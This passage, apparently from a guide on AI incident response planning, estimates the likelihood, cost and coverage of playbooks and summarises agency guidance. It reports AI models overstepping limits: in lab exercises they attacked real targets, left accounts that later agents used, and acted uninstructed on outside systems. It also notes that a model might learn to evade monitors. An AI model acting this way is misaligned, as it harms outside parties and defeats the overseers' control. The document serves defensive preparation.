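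Often there is no such test. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as that in its four incidents. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes how an earlier model's most worrying behaviour emerged only once staff were using it internally under monitoring. Ziosi and colleagues point out more generally that capability tests show what a model can do, which is only one part of a risk, and that developers have little guidance on how to combine the results with the other parts.

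### When copies of a model fail together

The formula assumes that runs are independent, but runs of one model often aren't. Copies share the same weights and usually the same instructions, so something that misleads one copy may mislead many. In four of the seven runs behind Anthropic's incidents, the same model was doing the same exercise and attacked the same target. In AISI's evaluation, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. AISI therefore warns that the 19 actions it reports were not separate incidents.

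When failures are correlated, p is lower for the same average failure rate, but each incident is larger. Suppose again that there are a million runs a year and one in a million fails, but that failures come in batches of 100 because a bad update reaches 100 agents at once. The average is still one failed run a year, but a batch now occurs only once every hundred years on average, so the chance of any incident in a given year falls from 63% to about 1%. When an incident does happen, it involves 100 agents, and a team that has rehearsed stopping only one may be overwhelmed.

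Planners should therefore estimate the probability of a shared failure as a separate scenario. They can count the changes that affect every copy at once, such as a new model version, a revised system prompt or a new tool, and estimate how often such changes might go wrong. With 20 changes a year and a 1% chance that each causes a serious fault, the probability of at least one serious fault in a year is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%, regardless of the number of runs.

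Correlation also weakens test results. A hundred runs of one scenario reveal a lot about that scenario but little about others, so testers who apply the rule of three to those runs will get an upper bound that is too low for the whole family of scenarios.

### How long an estimate stays valid

If the simulated comparison is roughly right, replacing one OpenAI model with the next multiplied the rate by more than four. If a testing company ran ten comparable exercises a year without filters, and the simulated rates held there, switching from Sol to Astra with nothing else changed would raise its yearly chance of at least one attempted attack from 48% (1 − 0.937¹⁰) to 97% (1 − 0.708¹⁰).

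Capabilities can jump even further. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network meant to be its hardest hacking test. Sol failed every run, while GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). The network had no security staff and the models' safeguards were off, so the result does not show that they could defeat a well-defended company. Still, a planner who had ruled out a scenario because no model could do the hacking would have had to put it back on the list. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

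Reassuring findings also go out of date. In December 2025, AISI reported that none of the models it had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, it was investigating the 122 runs. AISI says it had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

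Rates can also fall, so planners cannot assume that each new model is worse. In Anthropic's simulated replication of its most serious incident, Mythos 5 was willing to commit a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Planners do better to record the model, tools, permissions and instructions behind each estimate, and to repeat the estimate whenever one of these changes. A yearly review would be too slow for an operator that adopts a new model every few months.

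### Expert judgement

Planners have to ask people how likely an event is when it has never happened and nobody has tested it. One approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe is to choose representative scenarios, break each into a sequence of events, estimate each step from benchmarks and other indicators, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied it to nine models of cyber risk.

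The steps in a scenario are easier to judge than the scenario as a whole. Suppose an AI agent can leak customer records only if it gains access to them (10% a year), tries to send them out (5% if it has access) and gets past a filter (20% if it tries). Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of a leak each year. But if each estimate could be three times too high or too low, the true value could be between about 0.004% and 2.7%. Estimating each step separately also shows which ones experts disagree about, which may be more useful than the final figure. That figure will be badly wrong if the experts omit a route, such as an employee emailing the records because the agent asked for them.

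Experts' estimates can differ so much that the result depends on how they are combined. If three engineers give 0.1%, 1% and 20%, the median is 1%, the average is 7%, and the geometric mean (the cube root of their product) is 1.3%. The average depends almost entirely on the highest estimate. The engineer who gave it may be the only one who knows about an unprotected server, or she may simply be anxious. Planners should ask for her reasons before choosing a formula, and should collect the estimates separately so that the first number spoken doesn't influence the others.

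Experts can also agree and still be wrong. The people who built Zero Energy predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Anthropic's staff at first considered the company's incidents closer to operational failures, in which the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller analysis, the staff concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that belief. Both groups had better access to the evidence than an operator's own staff usually will.

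### The case for leaving likelihood out

Some planners would drop likelihood whenever they cannot estimate it within a factor of ten. Suppose a prepared response to scenario A would save $10 million, and A's probability is between 0.1% and 10%. The expected saving is then between $10,000 and $1 million. Scenario B would save $1 million and has a probability of 10% to 20%, for an expected saving of $100,000 to $200,000. Planners cannot tell from these figures which scenario deserves the playbook. Anyone who favours one scenario can pick a probability from A's range that supports it, and colleagues may later forget that the number was a guess. On this view, planners should choose by how much preparation would help and what it would cost. AISI took a somewhat similar view of its own incident, commenting that the behaviour was possible, sustained and new, and "that alone warrants attention".

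Planners who leave out likelihood in effect treat every scenario as equally likely. They would then always prioritize the worst imaginable event whose harm preparation could reduce. An operator might rehearse for the theft of a superweapon design instead of for its agents deleting customer records, even if the deletions happened every month.

Planners also rarely need a precise figure. They mostly need to know whether p is above the threshold at which a playbook is worth its cost. If that threshold is 2%, a scenario with a range of 5% to 50% passes and one with a range of 0.01% to 0.1% fails, although both ranges span a factor of ten. At high volumes, even great uncertainty about the rate may not matter. An operator with 10 million runs a year gets a probability above 99.9% whether the rate is one in a million or one in 100,000. (It should then ask how many incidents to expect, since 10 a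 year and 100 a year require different staffing.)

So it makes sense to keep likelihood but state it as a range. The objection is strongest when the range includes the threshold, as A's does. Planners can then try to narrow the range, for instance by searching their logs for near misses or running 300 realistic tests. If all 300 were clean, the upper bound on the rate per run would fall to 1%. Sometimes no practical test would help, because the scenario depends on a model that does not exist yet or an attacker nobody has identified. Planners should then write "unknown" instead of inventing a number, and judge the scenario by the other three criteria.

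## Judging how much preparation would help

Once planners have a rough idea of how likely a scenario is, they can ask how much a playbook would help if it happened. The criticality of preparation is

D = L(improvised) − L(prepared)

where L is the average loss if the scenario occurs, in dollars or any other unit that planners use consistently. "Improvised" means that competent staff respond without any relevant procedure. (Coverage, a separate criterion, accounts for the procedures they already have.) D can be negative, for example if a playbook sends staff to the wrong switch and they lose an hour.

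### Why the worst scenario may not need a playbook

Severity is the size of the loss, and D is the part of it that preparation can prevent. Suppose an AI developer learns that a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of its best model eight months ago, and that the theft will cost $2 billion. No response can get the copy back. A prepared team might warn other developers a day sooner, but this would hardly matter after eight months, so D is close to zero.

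Now suppose a retailer's customer service agent starts granting refunds to people who never bought anything. They tell their friends, and the payouts double every hour, starting with $1,000 in the first. After t hours the retailer has lost $1,000 × (2ᵗ − 1). A team with a playbook stops the agent after two hours and loses $3,000. A team that first has to find out who controls the agent's access to payments takes eight hours and loses $255,000. D is therefore $252,000, and each further hour of delay would roughly double the loss. The theft is nearly 8,000 times as severe, but a playbook would save far more money in the refund case.

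AI systems often work fast enough for delay to do this much harm. Microsoft warns that a gap in a safety classifier produces thousands of harmful outputs before a human reviewer sees the first. If a failure is faster still, the damage may be complete before anyone can respond, and D for a human response falls again.

D also depends on when staff notice the problem. If they noticed the theft while the thief was still copying the weights, a prepared team might cut the connection and prevent most of the $2 billion loss. Planners should therefore treat a theft in progress and a theft discovered months later as separate scenarios.

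To estimate D, planners can write two timelines. For the first, they ask the engineer who would be on call what she would do without a playbook, and mark each point where she would have to wait, guess or look for somebody. They then remove the delays that preparation would prevent to get the second timeline, and compare the losses in the two.

### What a team cannot improvise

Competent people can improvise much of a response, including calling meetings and drafting press statements, so a playbook made up of such steps adds little. Preparation is most valuable when a step takes longer than the incident allows.

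Some tools take weeks to build. An engineer can usually write a database query during an incident to find out which customers an agent has affected, but she would need more than an afternoon to build a control that withdraws one agent's permissions from thirty outside services without locking out the employees who share them. Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity argued in an abstract for the NIST workshop that teams have to contain an agent by limiting what it is authorised to do, rather than by isolating part of a network. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) bases its response framework on being able to see what a system is doing while it runs and being able to contain it. An operator needs to build both capabilities before an incident.

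Preparation can preserve evidence that would otherwise be lost. After an incident, staff can interview one another and reconstruct a rough timeline, but they cannot recover an agent's instructions and actions if the system deleted the logs overnight or never kept them. Engineers can often reproduce a fault in ordinary software by repeating the input. But Microsoft points out that an AI model may respond differently to the same prompt the next day, so the original log may be the only good record. The preparation can be as simple as keeping logs for longer and copying them before anyone restarts the agent.

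Staff may also need advance authority to shut a product down. They can decide during an incident which features to switch off, since this depends on what has gone wrong. But an engineer alone at 3 a.m. cannot authorise herself to suspend a product that earns $100,000 an hour, and will probably wait until somebody senior wakes up. Gesser, Gressel and colleagues, in *The Value of AI Incident Response Plans and Tabletop Exercises*, advise executives to think through such decisions before an incident. They also say that organisations often miss chances to contain an attack because they spend the first few days working out who should do what. This is plausible, but it is the opinion of lawyers at a commercial firm, who give no data.

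Outside organisations may have to act too. A company can contact its cloud provider after an incident starts, but it can't make the provider's night staff trust an unknown caller who wants them to shut down another customer's servers, so the two companies have to agree beforehand on named contacts, a way to verify callers, and what the provider will do. The company also needs a contact address that somebody reads, even at weekends, so that outsiders can report that its agent is attacking their servers.

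Finally, customers may need a fallback service, which support staff cannot create in the minutes it takes to write an apology. If a hospital uses an AI system to decide which scans a radiologist should read first, it needs another way to sort them and people who know how to use that method. In their example of a hiring tool accused of bias, Gesser and colleagues would have somebody find out which manual and automated alternatives exist and whether the tool feeds data into other critical systems. Without a fallback, people with the authority to shut a system down may not dare to do so.

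Much of D therefore comes from what a company builds or agrees in advance. An instruction to "withdraw the agent's permissions" helps little if staff have to phone thirty suppliers to carry it out. Planners should include the saving in D only if the company will also build the tools the playbook relies on.

### Gaps in detection, escalation and containment

Many of these preparations were missing in 2025, according to *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025). The report covers situations in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system, with potentially catastrophic results.

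Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Detection relied on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, and independent evaluators checked little of this work. Anyone can also modify an openly released model without supervision. These weaknesses limit what a playbook can achieve, since Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the danger. For some scenarios, a developer might therefore prevent more harm by improving its monitoring than by writing a longer playbook.

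Developers' safety frameworks also lacked a consistent approach to escalation and had no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. A single company can fix much of this with little effort, because it can set its own threshold and name the person who must act on it. Agreement between companies and governments takes longer. The report recommends that developers set up escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting and protect employees who raise concerns.

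The gap in containment is harder to close. Firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough, and the report calls for more research into containment. If nobody knows how to contain a certain kind of system, a playbook cannot supply the method, so D for that scenario will stay low until researchers find one or planners identify an earlier trigger.

Some of this has changed since 2025. The US agencies' definition of a control incident, for example, is a step towards the shared definition that RAND wanted. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) offers a guide that links three severity classes to specific scenarios. These classes can help a developer match the scale of its response to the incident, but planners still have to estimate D separately.

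### A plan for the weeks before anyone knows the cause

Preparation can also help when a fast response is not important. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, a presentation from In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US national security agencies, Brennen (2026) argues that every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because AI systems are so complicated that finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. The plan sets out what to do with the system while people look for the cause.

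Suppose an insurer discovers that its AI system is rejecting valid claims from one region, and engineers need three weeks to find out why. The insurer has three options, with invented costs:

| What the insurer does | Loss per day | Loss over 21 days |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the system running | $80,000 | $1,680,000 |
| Switches it off and lets claims wait | $50,000 | $1,050,000 |
| Sends the region's claims to trained assessors | $10,000 | $210,000 |

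If the insurer has no assessors ready, its best option is to switch the system off. The containment plan therefore saves $1,050,000 − $210,000 = $840,000, even if the unprepared insurer switches the system off within a minute. If it could find and train assessors in a week, it would lose $490,000 ($50,000 a day for seven days, then $10,000 a day for fourteen), and D would fall to $280,000. Preparing a fallback is worth most when setting it up would take a long time compared with the investigation.

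Staff who guess at the cause too early may also guess wrong. In-Q-Tel and a partner analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95% were unintentional, so a security team that began by looking for an attacker would usually have been wrong. The proportion may be different today because the sample predates modern AI agents, and some attacks may never have become public.

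Brennen also lists nine topics for an organisation's AI incident response policy. They include who makes decisions, how staff reproduce and verify an incident, how they preserve the chain of custody for affected systems and data, and when to watch a system instead of interrupting it. A team might learn who a hacker is by watching an agent the hacker controls, but customers remain at risk while it watches. A team that has not discussed this beforehand may spend the first hour of an incident debating whether to interrupt the agent.

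Even if every system must have a containment plan, the plans for minor systems can be short. For a tool that suggests meeting times, the plan could be one sentence telling staff to switch it off and use their calendars. If nobody can write a workable plan for a more important system, it is useful for the operator to find that out before deploying it.

### Does preparation reduce losses?

No published study seems to have measured whether plans or rehearsals reduce losses from AI incidents. The closest evidence comes from cybersecurity and medicine, and it is mixed.

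Most of the cybersecurity figures come from companies with something to sell. ASIS International's *How Proactive Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Costs* (2023) reports an estimate by IBM, which sells security services, that response plans can save more than $232,000 per data breach, or about 5% of the $4.45 million average cost. Marsh's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025), from an insurance broker, reports that organisations that regularly hold exercises are 13% less likely to suffer a material cyber event. But that figure concerns the likelihood of an event, and D is about the loss once one has happened. It would also be odd if practising for the aftermath of a breach prevented many breaches. Marsh attributes the result to the better security habits that planning encourages, but careful companies may be more likely both to hold exercises and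 to have good security.

Simple comparisons can also make precautions look useless, because firms often invest in security after a breach. Those with more precautions may therefore appear to suffer more attacks, as Gandal, Moore and colleagues explain in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. To avoid this problem, they analysed a survey of Israeli firms using an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much a firm invests but is otherwise unrelated to its risk of attack. They knew of no earlier econometric evidence that investing in defences made incidents less likely. Their study concerns prevention, so it doesn't show whether response plans work.

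Medical researchers can run better tests, partly because they can repeat a simulated emergency as often as they need. In *Simulation-based trial of surgical-crisis checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-room teams through 106 simulated crises. Each team had checklists for a randomly chosen half of its scenarios and worked from memory in the others. Teams missed 6% of life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without, and every team did better with them. After adjustment for other factors, checklists reduced the risk of missing a step by 72% (95% confidence interval 58% to 82%). This is strong evidence that written steps help trained teams in a simulation, though the trial did not measure effects on patient survival.

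Dryver, Knutsson and colleagues (2021), in *Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions*, found much less benefit. They ran 100 simulations with 347 staff at 22 Swedish primary care centres, and randomly gave some teams access to checklists. Teams with checklists were significantly faster at only one of ten emergency interventions, giving enough glucose or glucagon after a median of 632 seconds instead of 756. With ten comparisons, that difference could easily be chance. Unfamiliar equipment was a larger problem. Staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly 28 of 37 times, and in 9 of 49 simulations they had trouble finding the glucose.

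Practice may have helped more than the checklists. The median time to give oxygen fell from 186 seconds in the first scenario to 96 in the second, after staff had received feedback and had a chance to use their equipment. The scenarios differed, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. An engineer who has never used an emergency shutdown control is probably more like these staff than like a surgical team that works with its equipment every day.

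The most extensive evidence of effects on real patients comes from childbirth. In *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 studies of a programme in which midwives, doctors and other staff rehearse emergencies together. Improvements appeared in 37 of them. *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program* describes a retrospective study of births in which the baby's shoulder became stuck. The rate of nerve injury among the babies fell from 9.3% to 2.3% after all staff had trained for this emergency. But the PROMPT reviewers' own hospital uses the programme, and many of the studies compare results before and after training, so other improvements in care may explain part of the change.

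A large randomised trial in Scotland was less encouraging. Researchers assigned 12 maternity units to start the programme at different times and counted babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. Among 87,204 births, the odds of poor condition were 21% lower after the assigned start dates, but the confidence interval ran from 37% lower to 1% higher. The difference disappeared when the researchers used the units' actual start dates. Two units never started, others left out core sessions, and nobody could establish what share of staff had attended. The trial therefore tested an unevenly delivered programme, but training at a busy AI company might well be just as uneven.

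Papageorgiou and colleagues also describe a Cochrane review of 11 randomised trials with more than 300,000 patients. It found low-certainty evidence that interactive emergency training may make little or no difference to survival. A Dutch model suggested that the benefits of training faded after about three months unless staff repeated it.

Experts may still need to rehearse. In a simulated emergency with 19 teams of six clinicians, the teams that gave the right drug quickly tended to declare the emergency aloud sooner and to confirm instructions to one another. Team members' scores on knowledge tests were not clearly related to the team's efficiency. The sample is small, but the finding suggests planners shouldn't assume D is low just because everyone on the response team knows the system well.

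These percentages don't carry over directly to AI incidents, but the medical studies are good reason to doubt a timeline in which every prepared step works. The $252,000 saving in the refund case depends on staff being able to stop the agent within two hours. If there is a 50% chance that they cannot work the control and take eight hours anyway, D falls to $126,000.

A developer can also test its own estimate by running a small version of the surgical trial. It could give one of two teams a draft playbook and ask both to stop a misbehaving agent on a copy of the real system, then repeat the exercise with a different scenario and give the other team the playbook. Two teams are too few for a reliable estimate of D, but the developer would at least learn whether anyone can work out how to shut the agent down.

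## Counting planning cost and what existing procedures already cover

Planning cost (C) and coverage (k) are easier to estimate than likelihood because most of the evidence is inside the organisation. Staff can count the hours a playbook takes and try an existing procedure to see whether it works. Planners will still misjudge cost if they count only the time spent writing, and coverage if they assume a procedure works because its title sounds right.

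### What a playbook costs

The tools that a playbook's steps usually rely on may cost more than writing it, though the writing is the most visible cost. In *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, Saul (2026) asks operators to list every login that an AI system uses, including service accounts, access keys and tokens. For each one, they should record which part of the business depends on it, name a human owner, and test how to revoke it. He also wants them to keep logs of prompts, model versions and agents' decisions. In his experience, the teams that respond fastest have prepared better than others but have no more tools or people. He gives no figures, but his list suggests that much of the tooling cost is staff time rather than software licences.

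Logs can take more storage than planners expect, because an agent may act many times on a single request. BeyondTrust, an identity security company, found that coding agents requested about 1.28 million commands in four weeks from roughly 132,000 requests, or almost ten commands per request. The figures appear in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of a BeyondTrust-sponsored article on the news site BleepingComputer. An operator that planned for one log entry per request would need about ten times as many to record every command.

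A rehearsal can take fairly little time. In-Q-Tel (2026) offers a 60-minute role-playing exercise about a fictional AI system, so ten participants would spend ten hours in total, plus preparation. But an exercise is of little use if nobody fixes the problems it exposes. FedScoop's opinion piece *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* recommends that someone take responsibility for a specific correction for each delay or missing piece of information. Teams should then check that the correction worked. These corrections belong in the rehearsal budget and may well take more work than the exercise.

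Upkeep is the work of checking the playbook whenever the system changes. Some organisations already have to do part of this. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorising cloud services, calls for providers to persistently review whether their documented response procedures are effective. A provider under those rules should count only the extra hours that a new playbook adds to its reviews.

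Displaced work is whatever the staff would otherwise have done. If the only engineer who understands an agent's permissions spends a week on a playbook, she can't spend that week removing permissions the agent doesn't need, which might have prevented the incident. Planners should value her time at what the lost work was worth. If they have already counted her salary for that week, they should add only the amount by which the value of the lost work exceeds it, or they will count the same hours twice.

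Likelihood is estimated per year, so cost should be too. Planners can spread the one-off costs over the years they expect to use the playbook. The table shows invented costs for a playbook used for three years. Staff time costs $150 an hour, and 90 of the hours each year come from engineers whose usual work is worth $350 an hour.

| Part of the cost | Staff hours | First year | Yearly average over three years |
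|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 120, once | $18,000 | $6,000 |
| Tooling | 400, once | $60,000 | $20,000 |
| Rehearsal | 80 a year | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Upkeep (20 changes a year, 6 hours each) | 120 a year | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Extra value of displaced work | 90 a year of those above | $18,000 | $18,000 |
| Total | | $126,000 | $74,000 |

Writing accounts for only 8% of the yearly cost, so a manager who approves a playbook based on writing time alone is committing to about twelve times the cost she expects. Planners should fill in a table like this with their own hours, because tooling could take almost no time at a company that can already pause its agents and a huge amount at one that can't.

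Playbooks can also share tools. If three playbooks like this one need the same control for pausing agents, the company builds it once, and the three together cost $182,000 a year rather than $222,000. Planners who count the tool's full cost against each playbook in turn may reject all three, even though they would have been worth preparing as a group. Upkeep also costs less if every playbook refers to one current list of contacts and controls, because staff then have only one page to correct when somebody leaves.

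### Why a stale playbook can be worse than none

An outdated playbook can be worse than none. A team may follow its steps, believe they worked, and end its response while the agent is still running, whereas a team without a playbook knows that it has to find out how to stop the agent.

An up-to-date playbook saves the retailer whose false refunds double every hour $252,000 of the $255,000 it would otherwise lose. But if the agent has moved to a new payment account since anyone last checked the playbook, the team could revoke access to the old account and not notice until the tenth hour that refunds are still going out. The retailer would then lose $1,023,000, which is $768,000 more than it would have lost without a playbook.

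If q is the probability that the playbook is stale, having it is worthwhile on average only if

252,000 × (1 − q) > 768,000 × q

which means that q must be below about 25%. If each change to the system has a 2% chance of making the playbook wrong, and the retailer makes 20 changes a year, q passes 25% at the fifteenth change, after about nine months without a review.

The team could remove most of this danger by adding a step to watch the payouts for ten minutes after revoking access, so that it would learn almost at once if it had to improvise. It also helps to list at the top of the playbook the model, tools and accounts it was written for, so that the engineer on call can see whether they have changed.

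An outdated playbook also does harm before any incident, because planners may assume the scenario is covered and spend their time on something else. If the company can't keep a playbook up to date, it should withdraw the playbook and tell the people who would have used it.

### Checking coverage step by step

In terms of average losses (L), coverage is

k = [L(improvised) − L(existing)] ÷ [L(improvised) − L(prepared)]

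where "existing" means that staff respond with the procedures they have now. If the retailer's ordinary fraud procedure would stop the refunds after four hours, the loss is $15,000 and k is 240,000 ÷ 252,000, or 95%. A playbook would then save only another $12,000. If the fraud procedure took seven hours, k would be 51%.

To estimate L(existing), planners can check the scenario action by action:

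1. List the actions that the scenario requires, in the order the team would take them.
2. Beside each action, name the existing procedure that supplies it, the person who owns the procedure and the tool it uses.
3. Ask whether the procedure works when the AI system is the source of the trouble. An agent may have valid credentials, run in many copies, act on computers that the organisation doesn't own, or be able to alter the logs.
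4. Try the doubtful procedures on a copy of the system and time them.
5. Put those times into the loss estimate.

Here is how the first three steps might look at an invented developer with an ordinary security team:

| Scenario | Action needed | Existing procedure | Does it work here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thief copies model weights | Notice the copying | Alerts about large data transfers | Yes, unless the thief copies slowly |
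| | Cut off the thief | Revoke stolen passwords and keys | Yes |
| | Save evidence | Keep server and network logs | Yes |
| | Warn other developers and the government | Notify customers of a data breach | Partly: wrong recipients |
| | Limit use of the copy | None | No |
| Hostile text manipulates an agent | Notice the agent's odd actions | Alerts about malware and strange logins | No: the agent uses its own login |
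| | Stop the agent | Disconnect the affected machine | Partly: connected services may keep running its tasks |
| | Find the hostile text | Search email and web logs | Partly: the logs may omit what the agent read |
| | Undo the agent's actions | Restore from backups | Partly: this cannot recall emails or payments |
| Agent acts uninstructed on an outside system | Notice the activity | Alerts about attacks on the company's own network | No: the target is elsewhere |
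| | Stop the agent and similar ones | Disable one user's account | Partly: other copies carry on |
| | Save the model, its instructions and its actions | Copy the machine's disk | Partly: the model may run elsewhere |
| | Tell the outside victim | Notify customers of a data breach | No: the victim is not a customer |
| | Make a restart safe | Restore from backups | No: the same model may do it again |

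Of the three scenarios, the theft has the best early coverage, because stealing weights is much like stealing any other valuable file. Coverage of the other two has gaps from the start. Participants in NIST's workshop on AI incidents reported similar problems, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and logins may miss hostile instructions or a change in a model's behaviour, and isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach several connected services.

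Planners need to calculate k from the loss under the whole existing response, because the number of rows marked "yes" doesn't show how much loss the procedures prevent. Three of the five procedures for the theft work, but if the thief finished months ago, revoking his password prevents almost no further loss. The procedures also depend on one another. A team that can pause its agents in a minute gains little if it first learns about the attack from the news. For the agent on the outside system, the developer might estimate a loss of $900,000 if staff improvise, $700,000 with existing procedures (which stop one copy quickly but leave the others running) and $100,000 with a playbook. Coverage is then 200,000 ÷ 800,000, or 25%.

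### Procedures that match only in title

A company's document called "Revoking compromised credentials" may not cover an AI agent, because the procedure would have to reach every token the agent held, including any it had created for itself or received from another agent. Bennet (2026), in *CISA Shares Cyber Incident Lessons to Strengthen Federal Network Defense*, describes a response to a leaked password. In May 2026 CISA found administrators' passwords and internal code on public view in a contractor's personal account on GitHub, a site for sharing software. It took its development environment offline, reset the credentials and removed the responsible person's access. Those actions suit a leaked password but could miss some of an agent's tokens. TechRadar's contributor from Mitiga makes the same point about shutdown procedures, which may end an agent's process while its tokens remain valid.

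"Emergency shutdown" can also be misleading because the response may itself cause damage. Saul warns that killing an agent may corrupt the work of systems that depend on it, and that restoring an older model may break other services. He says some customers do more damage containing an incident than the attacker did. In such a case, L(existing) is higher than L(improvised), and k is negative.

A procedure may also exist but lack an essential detail. In FedScoop's imagined exercise, a security team detects someone using stolen credentials, but the analyst doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. The team also warns a federal partner without including the technical evidence needed to act on the warning. A planner who checked only the procedures' titles would have marked detection, containment and notification as covered.

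For each procedure, planners should ask when somebody last performed it on this system, how long it took and who authorised it. Often nobody will know. Planners can then give k as a range. The lower end counts only procedures staff have performed on the system, and the upper end counts every procedure likely to work. If the decision depends on where in the range k lies, testing the existing procedure will usually take less work than writing a new one.

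Planners may also overlook a procedure that covers an AI incident because its title does not mention AI, or because they consult only the security team. For example, the finance department's fraud procedure may let staff freeze outgoing payments within minutes, whether a person, a virus or an AI agent ordered them. A hospital's plan for a power cut may already include a way to sort scans by hand.

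### What published guidance supplies

Published guidance makes a playbook cheaper to write, but it doesn't add coverage until staff can carry out what it recommends. Even a template that halved the writing time in the cost table would lower the yearly cost only from $74,000 to $71,000. Guidance is useful mainly because it may reveal an action or a gap that planners had missed.

AI incident response mostly extends ordinary cybersecurity practice, in line with US policy. The government's AI Action Plan, which Raunak and Cihon quote, calls for adding AI incident response to "existing incident response doctrine". NIST's general 2025 guide, SP 800-61 Revision 3, is meant to make incident response part of an organisation's wider management of cyber risk. It arranges the work under six functions, which ExecutiveGov lists as govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. With few changes,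 a developer can use the guide to respond to the theft of model weights.

The NIST guide is less suited to incidents that an AI agent causes on its own. In Nelson's list of the roles AI can have in an incident, AI may be the victim or target, which fits the working definition that NIST shares with the AI playbook CISA led in 2025. It may also deceive people or multiply someone's efforts, for either an attacker or a defender. The list has no role for an agent that acts for neither. A planner can therefore expect the NIST guide and the CISA playbook to help most with attacks on an AI system, including many cases of hostile text, and least with actions nobody told the agent to take.

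The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, has adapted the older NIST response cycle. Its *AI Incident Response* (2026) covers types of AI incident, the response plan, playbooks, and a chart of who is responsible, accountable, consulted, and informed for each task. RockCyber, a consultancy that approves of this approach, judges that detection and containment change completely when a model takes the actions, while preparation and the review afterwards change only in part. This is one firm's opinion, but the coverage table has gaps in much the same places. A planner with only an afternoon could check detection and containment first.

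Japan's AI Safety Institute is more critical of the older frameworks, arguing that they do not adequately address AI systems when nobody can observe their reasons for acting or control their abnormal behaviour. A team responding to an incident in such a system can't tell how far the incident has spread, so it may shut down far more than it needs to. The losses from an unnecessary shutdown belong in L(existing), and planners could easily forget them. The institute's guide does not list best practices, so it is more useful for finding weaknesses in a procedure than for writing one.

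The ten practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026 deal most directly with agents that act uninstructed. National Law Review and The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* summarise them:

1. Technical controls: give each agent only the access it needs, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and build ways to end its activity quickly.
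2. Staff readiness: score severity, run drills, accept reports from outsiders, work with external auditors, and start a training run only when senior leaders are satisfied with the risk.
3. Monitoring: define what each agent may do, watch the model and the software and machines around it, and plant "canaries" that reveal when an agent has gone out of bounds.
4. Protection of the monitors: keep agents away from monitoring systems and logs, and attack the monitors in tests to find their weaknesses.
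5. Evidence: save model weights, logs and even the actions that the controls rejected, and have people verify the key facts.
6. Shutdown: stop the affected runs automatically, pause similar agents, revoke credentials and remove anything an agent left behind to regain access.
7. Recovery: rebuild from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, shutdown controls and other barriers work before restarting.
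8. Affected parties: notify every organisation whose systems an agent compromised, even if it was not the final target, and share timelines and transcripts with its responders.
9. Government: meet legal duties to report, then share further information on control incidents and near misses voluntarily.
10. The public: share details as early as feasible, where appropriate.

A few of these have no close equivalent in ordinary security procedures. When investigators use AI to help analyse the evidence, the agencies recommend cross-checking with models from a different family than the one under investigation. A related model might share the flaw that caused the incident and so fail to recognise it. For incidents during training, they recommend recovery steps that neither reinforce the behaviour nor make it harder to detect later. If a developer penalised the model each time a monitor caught it,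 for example, the model might learn to avoid the monitor rather than to stay within its limits.

The practices also require storage for weights, intermediate versions of a model and records of its reasoning, and keeping this material may conflict with a company's rules on deleting personal data. A National Law Review article suggests settling such conflicts before an incident. Companies can save some work by using a single risk assessment for several training runs.

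### The criticism of the October guidance

TechRadar's contributor objects that the October document is for AI laboratories, when many of the organisations that agents have harmed are not laboratories. Between July and October 2026, by his count, four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. He estimates from reports and documented cases that the true number is over 80. He says that about half of the incidents reached an outside party, and that none of the outside organisations on his list was training or evaluating an agent at the time.

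He describes the audience correctly, but the agencies chose it deliberately. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA said that the guidance is particularly for agents that have not yet been released, which often have reduced safeguards. The guidance can still protect outsiders if it leads laboratories to restrict their agents and warn victims sooner. For organisations that use agents, CISA and its partners published separate recommendations in April 2026, which include limiting what agents can access, managing their identities carefully and monitoring them continuously.

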